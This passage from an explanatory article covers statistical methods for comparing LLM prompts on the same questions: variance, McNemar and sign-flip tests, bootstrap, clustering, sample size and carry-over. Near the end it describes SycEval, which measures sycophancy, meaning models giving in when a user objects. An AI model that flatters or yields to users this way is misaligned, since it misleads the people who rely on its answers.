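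The example also leaves out sampling variance, which averages 1/6 for each model when success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. With one answer per question, the total variance is then 1/2 unpaired and 5/12 paired, so pairing removes only a sixth of it. With ten answers per question, pairing removes 42%. Chance variation in the answers also makes the correlation between observed scores lower than the correlation between success probabilities. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between success probabilities becomes a correlation of only about 0.17 between single scores. Someone who plans an experiment around a published correlation needs to know which of the two it is.

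### What the measurements show

Wang measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives typical figures, in percentage points, for two models that each solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
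| Different questions, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone lowers the difference needed from 11 points to 8, and averaging alone does the same. Together they lower it to between 2 and 4 points.

The distribution of success probabilities explains the symmetry between pairing and averaging. Wang found that these probabilities tend to pile up near 0 and 1, and that a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$ describes them well for a model with accuracy $p$. Under this distribution, question variance and sampling variance both equal $p(1-p)/2$. If two models have the same success probabilities, pairing removes all of the question variance and averaging removes all of the sampling variance, so each removes half of the total variance.

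As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of a paired difference, with one answer per question, is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. The rule corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the formula, the middle of Anthropic's range. It fails when a model is close to guessing. A model that guesses on every four-option question has a 0.25 probability of success on each one, so pairing has no differences in difficulty to remove.

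Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. Run B scored higher than run A throughout training. To see whether the result would hold for other tasks, Wang used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of 500 from the existing tasks, with replacement, and recalculates the scores. When Wang treated the two runs' scores as unrelated, the difference was not statistically meaningful. Keeping each task's two scores together gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's scores over five consecutive saved versions of the model raised it to 3.5.

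If luck were the only source of error, averaging five scores would have multiplied 1.7 by the square root of five, giving 3.8. The actual figure of 3.5 is not far off, which suggests that luck was most of what pairing had left. (Five saved versions of a model aren't quite five runs of one model, so the comparison is rough.)

Wang's published data on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, support the same conclusion. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, in points. The rows for different questions show Wang's figures for a single checkpoint multiplied by the square root of two. SWE-bench Pro is a related set of 731 tasks.

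| Comparison | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Different questions, unlimited answers | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Same questions, unlimited answers | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The last row is a limit that no one can reach, and it doesn't account for several tasks coming from the same piece of software, which would make the standard errors larger. Unlimited answers reduce the unpaired standard error on SWE-bench Verified by only about a fifth, but the paired one by almost nine tenths.

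For most of the benchmarks and models Wang examined, paired sampling variance was larger than paired question variance. Even between different finished models on MATH500, the question part of the paired standard error was usually less than half the sampling part. If a researcher already uses a paired design, more runs are therefore often a good way to gain precision, especially when new questions are hard to get.

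Lowering the temperature makes answers less random, but it is a poor substitute for more runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found about the same total variance at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, though most of it came from sampling at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2. A less random model gives the same answer more often, right or wrong, so when two models differ on a question, the difference tends to persist from run to run. Averaging over runs can't remove it.

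High precision also makes trivial effects detectable. Wang considers 100 true-or-false questions on which one model has a 60% chance of answering each correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the difference is certain to become statistically significant. Yet both models would score 100% if each answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer. Similarly, if a threat lowers every success probability from 61% to 60%, a paired experiment can establish that the effect is real, but the researcher still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

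### When questions account for most of the variation

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. It introduces Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores how inventive an answer is within the limits the task sets, for example when a model has to propose unusual uses for an object without giving it impossible properties. In an earlier collection of prompts, 89% of the items had gone to only one model, so a difference between two models could have arisen because one got harder items. The new study gave the same 80 items to 79 models, with one response per item.

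For the 58 models with a usable score on every item, differences between items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores and differences between models for 0.41%. The remaining quarter combines luck with the tendency of particular models to do well on particular items, and the two can't be separated with only one response per item. Tang and colleagues compared all 1,653 pairs of these models using both a paired and an unpaired test on the same scores, correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference was significant for 54 pairs in the paired test and for none in the unpaired test.

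Even 54 is only 3.3% of the pairs, so 80 items did not give a precise ranking even with pairing. The scores also measure inventiveness rather than accuracy, and the items come from eight different kinds of task, which probably adds to the variance between them. A benchmark of similar questions might gain less from pairing.

On the other hand, the comparison by Tang and colleagues understates what a paired design gains over a between-subjects one. They calculated that with 80 items, the paired test could reliably detect a gap of 0.041 between two models, and the unpaired test a gap of 0.069, on a scale from 0 to 1. But both tests used scores from the same items, so the unpaired test's margin of error was too wide because it allowed for differences in item difficulty that couldn't affect the gaps. In a between-subjects experiment, those differences would have made the gaps noisier. About three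 quarters of the variance comes from items, so the correlation between two models' scores is about 0.75, and the formula gives an unpaired standard error twice the paired one. The smallest gap a between-subjects experiment could reliably detect would therefore be around 0.08.

A researcher who tests both prompts on the same questions but analyses the results as if the questions were different loses the precision gained by pairing. In the 50-question example with ten runs, the gap between the prompts has a standard error of 2.4 points, but an unpaired analysis would give 6.5. The estimated gap is the same in both analyses. So if a study used the same questions and reports a separate margin of error for each prompt, overlapping margins don't show that the prompts performed equally well, and a reader needs the margin of error for the difference between them.

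### Do two prompts agree more than two models?

These measurements compare different models or checkpoints. A prompt experiment compares a model with itself, and there is good reason to expect closer agreement. Two models may have learned different facts, so a question that is hard for one can be easy for the other. But when the same model is tested under two prompts, a question about an enzyme it has never learned about is likely to stay hard whether or not the prompt contains a threat.

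Of these comparisons, the one between checkpoints is the most like comparing two prompts on one model, since checkpoints can be versions of a model that differ only by some further training. Putting Wang's figures for SWE-bench Verified into the paired variance formula gives a correlation of about 0.63 between single scores and about 0.99 between success probabilities. On SWE-bench Pro, the correlations are about 0.56 and 0.98. Almost exactly the same tasks were hard for the checkpoints, but chance variation in single answers obscured much of that agreement.

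Studies that changed the wording of prompts provide more direct evidence. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with four versions of the prompt. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score. Some questions suited particular models, which accounted for another 10.5%. All the terms involving the prompt together accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four versions.

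These figures suggest that rewording a prompt changes which questions are hard much less than changing the model does. But they somewhat understate the difference between any two wordings, because averaging over all four shrinks the prompt terms. Messing also chose wordings that left the task unchanged. An instruction to reason step by step may greatly change performance on arithmetic but have little effect on questions of fact, so it could lower the correlation considerably.

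In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity. They altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors, extra spaces or emotional phrases. For each model, they split the variance in right and wrong answers into a part that stayed with the question and a part that changed between versions of it. The second part was up to half of the total. The share that stays with the question is roughly the correlation between scores on two randomly chosen versions, so that correlation was around 0.5 even for the most sensitive models.

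Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from luck, and they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. Wherever answers were random, the correlation between success probabilities must have been higher than the measured one. Many of their alterations also damage the text of the question, which a threat doesn't do. Added context such as personas and emotional phrases is closer to a threat, and its effect depended heavily on the model. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful addition lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.6 points and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 14.8 points.

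So the success probabilities of two mild variants of a prompt probably do agree more closely than those of two models, but their observed scores may not. Even if the two prompts are identical, the correlation between their scores with one answer per question can't exceed the question variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.375 in the running example. That is near the bottom of the range of correlations Anthropic reports for pairs of different models. The limit is higher when answers are more consistent, as with the LeetCode problems that models usually either passed on all five attempts or failed on all five.

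A researcher can find this limit by running the baseline prompt twice on the same questions and correlating the two sets of scores. Suppose the two baseline runs have a correlation of 0.4. If the baseline and threat runs also have a correlation of about 0.4, the threat has left the relative difficulty of the questions roughly unchanged, and more runs will keep improving the estimate of its average effect. If their correlation is only 0.2, the threat affects some questions quite differently from others, and the researcher will need more questions as well as more runs.

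## How are paired answers tested, and how many questions are enough?

A gap in accuracy between two prompts may be larger than luck would produce, or it may not, and paired answers have their own tests for telling which. Take a model that answers 200 questions once with an old prompt and once with a new one. Each question falls into one of four cells:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
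|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 110 | 12 | 122 |
| Old prompt wrong | 28 | 50 | 78 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 61% to 69%. The 28 and the 12 are discordant pairs, questions that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with the other. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these. With *b* discordant pairs in favour of the new prompt and *c* in favour of the old one,

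$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(28-12)^2}{40} = 6.4$$

If the prompts were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 1.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.011. An unpaired test, which treats 122 out of 200 and 138 out of 200 as results from different questions, gives a p-value of about 0.09. By the usual 5% threshold, the gain is significant only in the paired test.

The test uses only the 40 discordant pairs because the other 160 questions count equally for both prompts. If the choice of prompt makes no difference, the model has the same probability $p$ of answering a given question correctly with either one. The chance that it is right only with the new prompt is $p(1-p)$, and the chance that it is right only with the old prompt is $(1-p)p$. These are equal however hard the question is, so each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either prompt, and the 40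 pairs should split roughly 20 to 20.

Adding 1,000 questions that the model gets right under both prompts would leave the p-value at 0.011 but shrink the gain in accuracy from 8 points to 1.3. Concordant questions affect the estimated size of the average effect, but not the test of whether there is one.

The chi-squared formula is an approximation. An exact version calculates the chance that 40 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12, which is 0.017. A third version, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.012. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these and two other versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. The exact test gave a false positive only 2% of the time on average, when 5% was allowed, so it also misses real differences that the others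 would detect. The chi-squared test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% and was almost as good as the chi-squared test at detecting real differences, so it seems the best default.

The choice between the chi-squared and exact tests matters only in borderline cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports one from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts. Two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054. A researcher should choose the test before seeing the answers.

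An experiment with many questions can still have few discordant pairs. With five, the exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level even if all five favour the same prompt. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people equally, calculates that detecting a 3-to-1 split reliably takes about 30 discordant pairs. Its test of refusals has 50 pairs, so about 60% of them would have to be discordant.

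*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies McNemar's test to a prompt experiment with 164 programming problems and reports the ratio *b*/*c* as an odds ratio. In the example above, that ratio is 28/12, or 2.3. The odds ratio computed from the overall accuracies of 69% and 61% is only 1.4, because that calculation mixes questions of different difficulty.

### Several answers to each question

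McNemar's test needs one answer per question from each prompt. If the model answers each question ten times, matching up the runs and counting ten pairs per question would treat repeated answers as new questions. Instead, the researcher can reduce each question to a single number, the difference between its two success rates. Here are eight questions with ten runs per prompt:

| Question | Baseline | Threat | Difference |
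|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | −40 |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| 7 | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| 8 | 50% | 30% | −20 |
| Average | 62.5% | 42.5% | −20 |

The t-test on these differences has four steps.

1. Average the differences, which gives −20 points.
2. Compute their standard deviation, dividing by $n-1$. Here it is 15.1 points.
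3. Divide by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error, 5.3 points.
4. Divide the average by the standard error to get *t* = −3.7, and compare this with the t-distribution with $n-1 = 7$ degrees of freedom.

The p-value is 0.007, and the 95% confidence interval is a drop of 7 to 33 points. The number of runs doesn't appear in the calculation, but more runs make each difference less noisy, which lowers the standard deviation in step 2.

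A sign-flip permutation test doesn't rely on a bell curve. If the threat has no effect on any question, the labels "baseline" and "threat" are arbitrary, and swapping them for one question only flips the sign of that question's difference.

1. Compute the average difference, −20 points.
2. List every way of assigning plus and minus signs to the eight differences. There are $2^8 = 256$.
3. Compute the average for each.
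4. Find the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one, in either direction.

Six of the 256 are, so the p-value is 0.023. With $n$ questions, the smallest p-value the test can give is $2/2^n$, according to *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which traces the test to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in 1935. That minimum is 0.008 for eight questions and 0.06 for five, so five questions cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level.

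The list of sign patterns soon becomes too long to go through. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists every pattern for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 at random for 36. With random draws, the researcher should add 1 to both the count of extreme averages and the number of draws, as *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) does. Otherwise the p-value can be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes.

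The sign-flip test is exact when the threat has no effect on any question and both prompts get the same number of runs. If the threat helps a few questions a lot and slightly harms many others, the average effect can be zero even though the differences are not symmetric around zero, and the test is then no longer exact. With one answer per question under each prompt, the test is the same as McNemar's exact test.

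The third method is the bootstrap, which needs care about what to resample. The job-search company Indeed published a recipe in 2026:

1. Draw as many questions as the experiment has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all its runs with both prompts.
3. Compute the difference in accuracy on this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

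Indeed compared this resampling method with others in a simulation where the true accuracy was 70%. The table gives results for 200 questions with five runs each. A good method produces narrow intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
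| Questions, then runs within each question | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Questions, then one run of each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Questions, after a majority vote among the runs | 0% | 8.9 points |

The second and third methods give too much weight to chance variation between individual runs. The majority vote measures a different quantity from the accuracy of a single run, since a model that is right 70% of the time on every question would be right 78% of the time by a majority vote of three runs. The simulated questions hardly differed in difficulty, which exaggerates the contrast between the methods, but resampling whole questions is correct in general.

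Indeed then used the paired version to compare two prompts on MMLU-Pro, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for a direct answer. On 1,351 mathematics questions with five runs each, reasoning raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 42.3 points (interval 39.3 to 45.1) and lowered Qwen 3 8B's by 1.0 point (interval 0.4 to 1.6). On biology, reasoning seemed to lower Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 17.4 points. However, the script couldn't read 31% of its reasoned replies, compared with 2% of its direct ones, and an interval can be narrow even when the scoring has this kind of problem.

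For plain accuracy with a few hundred questions, the t-test and the bootstrap give nearly the same interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated, while Indeed prefers the bootstrap because the same code also works for other kinds of score.

### When there are only a few questions

On the eight questions above, the bootstrap interval for the drop is roughly 10 to 29 points, narrower than the t-test's 7 to 33. It's too narrow because eight questions give only a rough estimate of how much effects vary, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that uncertainty.

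*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, shows that many confidence intervals are unreliable when a test has few questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, implies that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. The researchers simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often various intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single model's accuracy contained it 92.5% of the time. The rate was lower in smaller tests, and the bootstrap didn't fix this. For paired comparisons in small tests, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true value much less often than intended.

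For example, if a model's answers to 20 questions are equally correct under both prompts, every difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and the formula gives an interval of 0 ± 0 points. But even if 10% of questions were discordant on average, a set of 20 would contain no discordant pairs about 12% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. It first draws many combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a broad prior distribution, without using the data. It then weights each combination by how probable the four counts in the table of right and wrong answers would be under that combination, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. For the accuracy of one model with one prompt, they also recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula that doesn't shrink to zero width when the measured accuracy is 0% or 100%.

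Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same distribution the method starts from. When the true accuracies came from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones. Other simulations suggest that a few hundred questions are enough for the simpler methods. Kotawala tried four versions of McNemar's test and the bootstrap on 500 simulated questions, and all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%.

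### Questions that share a passage or a template

All of these tests treat the questions as independent. When several questions share a passage, a paired analysis needs a clustered standard error too, because a threat that disrupts the model's reading of the passage can affect all of them. Miller's version for paired differences can be written as

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left[\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\right]^2}$$

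where $d_i$ is the difference on question *i*, $\bar d$ is the average difference and *c* runs over the passages. The researcher adds up the deviations within each passage before squaring them, so unrelated deviations mostly cancel. If five questions on each passage always move together, each sum is five times a single deviation, and the standard error is $\sqrt 5$, or 2.2, times as large.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a single model's score. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. Clustering may matter less in a paired comparison, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same with both prompts. The increase in standard error then depends on how similar the prompt's effect is for questions on the same passage.

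Templates can be worse than passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic. When each problem came from a different template, accuracy varied from set to set with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual correction is the design effect,

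$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of questions per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same template. In Qiu's data $\rho$ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7. The 100 problems were therefore worth about 13 independent ones. (These are single scores again. For a paired comparison, $\rho$ should be the correlation between differences.)

Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by their 14 subjects, about 859 per subject. For one pair of models, the correlation between differences within a subject was 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap between the models from 432 to 13,621.

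That correction may be too severe. Subjects should count as clusters only if another edition of the benchmark would cover different ones. A passage is one of many that the test's writers could have picked, but a subject such as biology may be a permanent part of the test. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a large design effect when the mix of groups varied between draws. When every draw had the same mix, the ordinary confidence intervals were wide enough.

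Clustered methods also need enough clusters. With 100 problems from ten templates, Qiu's bootstrap of whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. With 40 software tasks from two code repositories, the intervals contained it 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did, because there were no other repositories to draw in resampling. Qiu got much better results by estimating $\rho$ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match.

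The sign-flip test can also handle clusters if it flips the signs for all the questions in a group together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can set up software environments, does this with 14 families of related tasks. That gives 16,384 possible sign patterns, which is more than enough to allow a small p-value.

### How many questions to ask

A researcher planning an experiment has to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. Miller's formula then gives the number of questions for a paired design:

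$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{R_0} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{R_1}\right)$$

Here the symbols match those used earlier for the two prompts:

- $n$ is the number of questions, each asked with both prompts.
- $\delta$ is the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting, so 3 points is 0.03.
- $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false positive. For 5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96.
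- $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing a true difference of size $\delta$, and $1-\beta$ is the power. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.
- $\omega^2$ is the paired question variance, meaning how much the prompt's effect on the success probability varies between questions.
- $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the average sampling variances with the baseline and the new prompt.
- $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the numbers of runs per question with each.

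The two *z* values add up to 2.8, so the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An effect of only 1.96 standard errors would come out significant about half the time.

Miller's example sets $\delta$ to 3 points and leaves out sampling variance. The paper gives a result of 969 shared questions, using a mistaken $\omega^2$ of 1/9. With the corrected value of 1/12, the result is about 727. Using separate questions for each prompt would take about 1,454 per prompt, or 2,908 in all.

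All these figures are too low for an ordinary experiment, because they ignore luck. With a sampling variance of 1/6 for each prompt, as Miller's example implies, the formula gives:

| Runs per question with each prompt | Shared questions needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 7,268 |
| 5 | 1,309 | 13,090 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 20,360 |
| Unlimited | 727 | – |

If there is only one answer per prompt, a simpler version works from the share of discordant pairs. The smallest effect that a test can detect with 80% power is about

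$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{discordant share}}{n}}$$

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to methods for answering questions about videos. Two ways of choosing frames gave discordant results on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points. In other comparisons on the same benchmark, 2.5% to 7.5% of pairs were discordant, and the smallest reliably detectable differences were about 3 to 5 points. In the McNemar example, where 20% of pairs were discordant, the smallest is 8.9 points. The observed gain of 8 points was significant, but a repeat of the experiment could easily miss a true effect of that size.

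Kotawala warns about a shortcut that can give only about half the required sample size. A researcher multiplies a sample size for unpaired data by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the scores with the two prompts. The result is too small if the starting figure allows for the variance of only one score instead of both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut turns 736 questions into 515, but 1,028 are needed. With 515 questions, the chance of detecting the difference is about 51% instead of 80%. Working from the variance of the differences, as Miller's formula does, avoids this mistake. Kotawala doesn't establish how common the mistake is in published work.

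### More questions or more runs

In the table above, going from one run per question to ten cuts the number of questions needed by 72% but nearly triples the number of answers. So if questions are plentiful and answers are the main cost, one run per question is best. Messing found that, for a fixed number of calls on MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using earlier data to divide the calls among questions, prompt wordings and repeats.

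New questions are often expensive, though. Zhou and colleagues worked out the best number of runs for a single score when a new question costs $c_q$ and an answer costs $c_a$. The same reasoning for a paired design gives

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}\times\frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of the two sampling variances. In Miller's example $\sigma^2/\omega^2$ is 2, so if a question costs as much as 50 answers, ten runs per prompt is about right. If the threat affects all questions almost equally, $\omega^2$ is close to zero and even more runs are worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per question are enough for a rough estimate of the variances for single scores, so a small pilot can guide the choice.

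Runs needn't be spread evenly across questions. Halving the error from random variation between runs takes four times as many runs, but a question the model always answers the same way needs few. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives each question a few runs, then allocates more to those whose answers vary most. The classic rule makes the number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of a question's answers, so a question with a success probability of 0.5 gets five times as many as one with 0.99. The researcher still has to weight every question equally in the final average.

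### Questions the model always or never gets right

Many benchmark questions are so easy or so hard for a model that switching prompts doesn't change the result. These questions make the test larger but add little evidence. For instance, if a prompt raises accuracy by 10 points on 200 questions and the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the effect is 2.83 standard errors from zero. Adding 800 questions that never change uses four fifths of the total budget and lowers the average effect to 2 points, which is still 2.78 standard errors from zero.

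If a researcher drops the questions that the model always gets right with the baseline prompt, the test can't detect whether a threat makes the model get them wrong. Dropping the questions it always gets wrong likewise hides any improvement on them. Five correct answers out of five also don't prove that the model always gets a question right, since a model with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly will get all five right 59% of the time.

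Researchers who select questions of middling difficulty should choose them using pilot runs and compare the prompts on fresh runs. If the same runs serve both purposes, dropping every question that the baseline got right leaves a set on which the baseline was unlucky, and almost any new prompt will look better. Even with fresh runs, the result applies only to questions like those kept.

### Testing many prompts

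A researcher who tries 20 useless prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Several standard corrections reduce this risk. Suppose five new prompts, each compared with the baseline, have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.30.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
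|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method sets the p-value threshold at 5% divided by the number of tests. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, relaxes it for each larger one and stops at the first p-value that fails. Both keep the chance of *any* false positive below 5%, but Holm's never finds fewer effects, so the main reason to use Bonferroni's is simplicity. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, which suits a search for promising prompts better than a claim that a particular prompt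 works.

Comparing every new prompt with the same baseline answers makes the test results correlated, because a baseline score that is low by chance makes all the new prompts look better. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections for multiple tests remain valid however the tests are related.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions needed. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies that number by 2.11. By the same formula, correcting for 20 comparisons would raise Miller's requirement from 727 questions to about 1,380. The number of possible comparisons can grow quickly with the number of prompts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tests 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency, which would allow 351 pairwise comparisons for each model.

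One way to limit the number of significance tests is to name a few main comparisons in advance. *Qistas* tests only whole categories and reports intervals for individual subject areas. Indeed also treats its ten intervals for reasoning prompts as descriptive.

Checking the p-value repeatedly and stopping once it falls below 5% is another form of multiple testing, even with a single prompt. A researcher who wants to check results along the way can use a stricter threshold that stays valid whenever the experiment stops. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, the stricter threshold multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15.

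## When can a same-question comparison still mislead?

The oldest objection to asking the same question twice comes from research on people. Someone who has already answered a question may do better the second time through practice, or worse through fatigue. They may also guess the experiment's purpose and answer to fit it, or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Researchers call the effect of an earlier condition on a later response carry-over, and recruiting more people doesn't remove it.

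In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested how much this matters in political surveys. In six experiments, they compared the usual design, which measures opinions once, after the treatment, with designs that measure them twice. Both approaches tended to give the same results, but measuring twice was much more precise. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably, the usual design needed about 1,000 people, while the repeated designs needed 200 to 600.

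Only one of the six experiments gave the same people both treatments, as a paired prompt experiment does. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 13,163 people and six experiments in each of three samples. One experiment compared support for government spending on "welfare" with support for spending on "assistance to the poor". In one sample, support for "assistance to the poor" was 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when each person saw only one wording, and 16 points higher when each person saw both.

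Across all 18 comparisons, asking people twice shrank the effects by 20% on average and roughly halved the standard errors. In the nine where people got both treatments, the shrinkage was 15% and not statistically significant. A design that shrinks effects by 20% but halves the standard errors still gives estimates closer to the true effect on average, unless that effect is more than about 4.3 times the usual design's standard error. Jordan and colleagues recommend asking twice for most survey experiments.

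Randomizing the order of the conditions removes part of the problem. Suppose a threat lowers accuracy by 10 points, and a subject who has seen it is still 4 points worse when the baseline comes next. The gap is −10 points on first askings but only −6 on second askings, so the average is −8. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, give the general result for an average of the two:

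$$\text{estimate} = \tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the true average effect, and $\delta$ is the carry-over from baseline to threat minus the carry-over from threat to baseline. In the example, $\delta$ is 0 − (−4) = 4 points. Carry-over that is equal in both orders cancels. If practice adds 5 points to whichever answer comes second, it does not bias the comparison when the order is random, but if the baseline always comes first, the estimated effect of the threat is 5 points too high.

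Researchers sometimes test for carry-over and average the two askings if the test finds nothing significant. Liu and Zhang show that this test is too weak to rely on. With the data from the welfare experiment by Clifford and colleagues, the test could reliably detect only a $\delta$ of at least 0.34 on a three-point scale. If $\delta$ were 0.19, the 95% confidence interval from this two-step procedure would contain the true effect only 43% of the time.

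### Why separate calls avoid carry-over

A language model computes its reply from its weights, which normally stay fixed between calls, and from the text it receives. If that text contains nothing from an earlier trial, the earlier trial can't affect the reply. Repeating a question therefore can't cause fatigue, practice effects or attempts to match an earlier answer. The model may still infer from a single prompt that someone is testing it, but asking the question twice doesn't make that more likely.

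Carry-over occurs whenever something from one trial reaches the next. If both prompts are used in the same conversation, the model can read its first answer, and if it repeats that answer half the time, the measured effect is half its true size. Some chat apps save notes about past conversations and add them to later prompts, so a researcher should turn this memory off. An agent (a model that can use tools such as a file editor) may leave code or notes that help with the same task under the next prompt, so the researcher should restore a clean copy of the files before every trial.

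A provider may also update the model partway through an experiment. If all the baseline runs came first, any resulting change in accuracy would look like an effect of the threat. Alternating between the prompts guards against this.

### Prompts that change two things at once

Two prompts tested on the same questions may still differ in more ways than the researcher intended. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark that measures sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user disagrees. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made after. On mathematics problems, it reports sycophancy rates of 61.75% for early objections and 56.52% for late ones, and attributes the gap to timing.

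In SycEval's two mildest kinds of objection, the early and late versions differ in content as well as timing. The late version says only that the user thinks the model is wrong. The early version comes before the model has answered, so it names an answer of its own. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also names an answer, and measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points.

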